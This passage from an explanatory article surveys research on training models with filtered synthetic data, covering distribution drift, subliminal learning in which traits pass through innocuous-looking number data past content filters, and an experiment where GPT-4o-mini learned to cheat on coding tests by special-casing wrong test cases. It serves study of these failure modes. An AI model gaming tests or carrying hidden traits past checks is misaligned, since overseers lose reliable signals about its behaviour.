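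If K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of every sample by e^r and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t rounds, the result matches the optimum of reward training with a KL penalty of β = 1/t. Each additional round therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty, although nobody calculates a reward. For any K above 1, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, until only samples with the highest reward remain.

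A strict pass/fail test doesn't change the relative probabilities of the samples that pass. Repeated filtering and training therefore converges to the filtered distribution, which a perfect learner would reach in one round and keep in later rounds. If the reward is graded, the process can instead converge to a single sample.

Tests that involve chance also keep removing variety. Two equally good images can get different verdicts from a panel of raters, so every round gives the less favoured kinds another chance to fail. If the quality test from the street example keeps the same pass rates and each generator reproduces its training mix exactly, the shares change as follows:

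| Training data | Day | Dusk | Night | KL(source, result) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted images, 1 round | 72% | 24% | 4% | 0.21 |
| Accepted images, 3 rounds | 87% | 13% | 0.5% | 0.70 |
| Accepted images, 5 rounds | 94% | 6% | 0.06% | 1.31 |
| Half real, half accepted, many rounds | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 0.04 |

Ferbach and colleagues saw a similar drift on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They retrained an image generator ten times, each time on 2,500 images selected from 50,000 generated ones. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes, as expected. When they rewarded confidence in any class, the class shares still became more and more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

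### Mixing in real data

In the last row of the table, real data restores some of the night scenes that the filter removes each round, so their share settles at 12.5%. This is still below the 20% in the source, so real data stops the decline but doesn't remove the bias.

Ferbach and colleagues give a general bound. If each round uses λ synthetic samples for every real one, and λ is less than 1/(K − 1), then

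KL(model, real data) ≤ −ln(1 − λ(K − 1)).

With four images to choose from, the bound applies only if synthetic data makes up less than a quarter of the mix. At one synthetic sample for every five real ones, it allows a divergence of up to 0.92. In practice, the loop can work with more synthetic data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, with one synthetic sample for every two real ones, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose. That ratio is probably far outside the range where the bound applies, since keeping 2,500 of 50,000 images suggests that K, the number of images to choose from, was 20.

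Real data is a weaker defence when someone manipulates which outputs are selected. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that real data moved the CIFAR-10 generator back towards the true distribution, but a limited amount did not undo the effect of malicious selection.

### How accurate the filter must be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, examine a single round in which the inputs are real and only the labels are synthetic. A generator assigns one of two labels to each input and gets a share p of them wrong. T and F are again the filter's true and false acceptance rates. With unlimited data, a classifier trained on the accepted examples has an accuracy of 100% if

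p < T/(T + F),

and 0% if p is larger. The condition is equivalent to (1 − p)T > pF, which means that correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering. When the wrong labels are in the majority, the classifier learns the exact opposite of the truth.

The threshold is 50% without a filter and 100% with a perfect one. It would be 57% with the language-model judge of database queries described earlier, and 76% with the small trained filter from the same comparison.

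The jump in accuracy from 100% to 0% depends on having only two labels and unlimited data. In simulations with finite data, accuracy changed gradually, and one weak filter gave better results with about 10,000 examples than with more.

On real tasks, a less accurate filter can be enough. Feng and colleagues trained a model on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. It got 20.2% of answers within 1% of the true values. A new model trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers did worse than the original, while perfect filtering nearly doubled the accuracy. Filtering broke even at a threshold of about 0.65, which corresponds to passing every correct answer and 54% of the wrong ones.

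About two thirds of the answers that pass such a filter are wrong, so the two-label theorem would predict that training on them fails. A likely reason it didn't fail is that most of the wrong answers were close to correct. 67% of the original model's answers were within 2% of the correct value, and small errors in different directions can partly cancel out in training.

The original model also often generated an accurate answer without ranking it first. At least one of its 50 most likely answers to a problem was within 1% of the correct value 60.4% of the time, but its top-ranked answer was that accurate only 19.2% of the time.

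A stronger model isn't necessarily a better filter. In a news summarization experiment, Feng and colleagues generated summaries with a fine-tuned Llama-2 and kept those with the lowest perplexity under a chosen model. Training on summaries selected by the same Llama-2 produced a better model than the original. Selection by a fine-tuned Llama-3, which writes better summaries, worked no better than random choice. Their estimates of the threshold for each filter predicted this ranking before any training. The apparent self-improvement relied partly on outside data, because the selected summaries came from a larger pool of real articles than the one used to train the original model.

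The three theories reach different conclusions largely because they let different things vary:

| | Yi and colleagues | Ferbach and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the generator produces | Numbers with a fixed spread | Samples from any distribution | Labels for real inputs |
| What the filter does | Accepts a fixed region | Favours higher rewards | Passes labels at fixed error rates |
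| Rounds | One and many | Many | One |
| Outcome | Converges to the centre of the region | Only the highest reward remains | Succeeds if most accepted labels are correct |
| Loss of variety | Excluded by assumption | Part of the result | Not modelled |

An image pipeline with a graded judge most closely matches the setting Ferbach and colleagues study. The work of Feng and colleagues is a better guide for a pipeline that writes answers to real questions and runs only once.

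### Traits that a content filter can't see

A test can let an unwanted trait through to the next model even when it works as intended, without bias or errors. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a language model passes on a trait through data that looks unrelated to that trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the original design:

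1. Give a "teacher" model a system prompt, a standing instruction, that it loves some animal, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student", another copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. Ask the student 50 questions such as what its favourite animal is, 100 times each.

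The student often names the teacher's animal, although every example it saw was a list of numbers. For wolves, the untrained model's rate was 8.9%. The effect varied greatly with two settings. One was the rank of LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights, where a higher rank means a larger addition. The other was whether the system prompt named the assistant as Qwen or ChatGPT:

| Prompt in training | Prompt in evaluation | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
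|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Subliminal learning disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1. They conclude that it is a fragile artifact of LoRA settings and context. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also calls it apparently brittle.

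*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) limits that conclusion. It reports two changes that strengthened the effect: adding extra tokens to the student's system prompt in both training and evaluation, and training only the table that converts tokens into numbers. Both changes produced subliminal learning in Llama-3 models, which had shown little of it under the standard recipe. Failing to find the effect with one recipe is therefore weak evidence that a pipeline is safe.

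*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises several overlapping explanations that researchers have proposed. Some tokens are entangled, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". Much of the signal lies at the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, and hiding those positions from the student mostly stops the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect through a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activity. The teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector, and the student learns a similar one.

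Under any of these explanations, the trait shows up as slight shifts in frequency across thousands of answers, so a filter that checks one answer at a time has nothing to reject. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* also cites work in which data selection alone passed on hidden traits, so filtering can also introduce them. One possible defence is to examine the student instead of the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identified acquired traits from changes to the student's weights, without access to the training examples.

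### Learning to cheat from honest answers

A related experiment used data with a visible connection to the unwanted behaviour. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a model can learn to cheat from examples in which every final answer is honest.

They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by cheating, that is, by treating the wrong case as a special exception. A system prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if that required cheating, and it cheated 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem to find honest ones, used a language-model judge to remove cheats, and caught two or three more by hand, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned the same model on these examples with the system prompt removed.

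On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original. Keeping the system prompt in the training data reduced cheating. The increase probably came from training on the reasoning before each answer. In the filtered data, 50% of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. The filter checked only the final program, so training reinforced this reasoning too.

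To test whether this was subliminal learning, ariana_azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same data, reasoning that a purely subliminal effect would not carry over to them. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before the training. Even so, every model cheated more than when it was trained with the prompt left in. The researchers conclude that the effect is not purely subliminal, although a subliminal component may explain why it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini.

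In the comments under the post, one reader disputed the main comparison, in which honest examples without the prompt produced nearly as much cheating as dishonest examples with it. The reader argued that keeping the prompt may teach a model to cheat only when told to, so the second figure is a poor benchmark. Others asked for a run that trained on the programs without the reasoning, which the researchers agreed would be informative. A reply on the Alignment Forum copy noted that the filter makes training differ from evaluation, since it removes cheating answers only from training.

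The result comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and the researchers say it is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. But a data pipeline could easily make the same prompt swap. If a bandit algorithm chooses prompts by acceptance rate, it may favour one that encourages the generator to pass the tests by any means, and the developer may then drop that prompt from the training data.

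*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes the reverse swap, generating answers with prompts that discourage misbehaviour and then training on them as if the prompts had permitted it. This kept models from learning to write special exceptions for incorrect tests, overwrite the code that evaluates them, or flatter users, even though the training signal mistakenly rewarded such behaviour.
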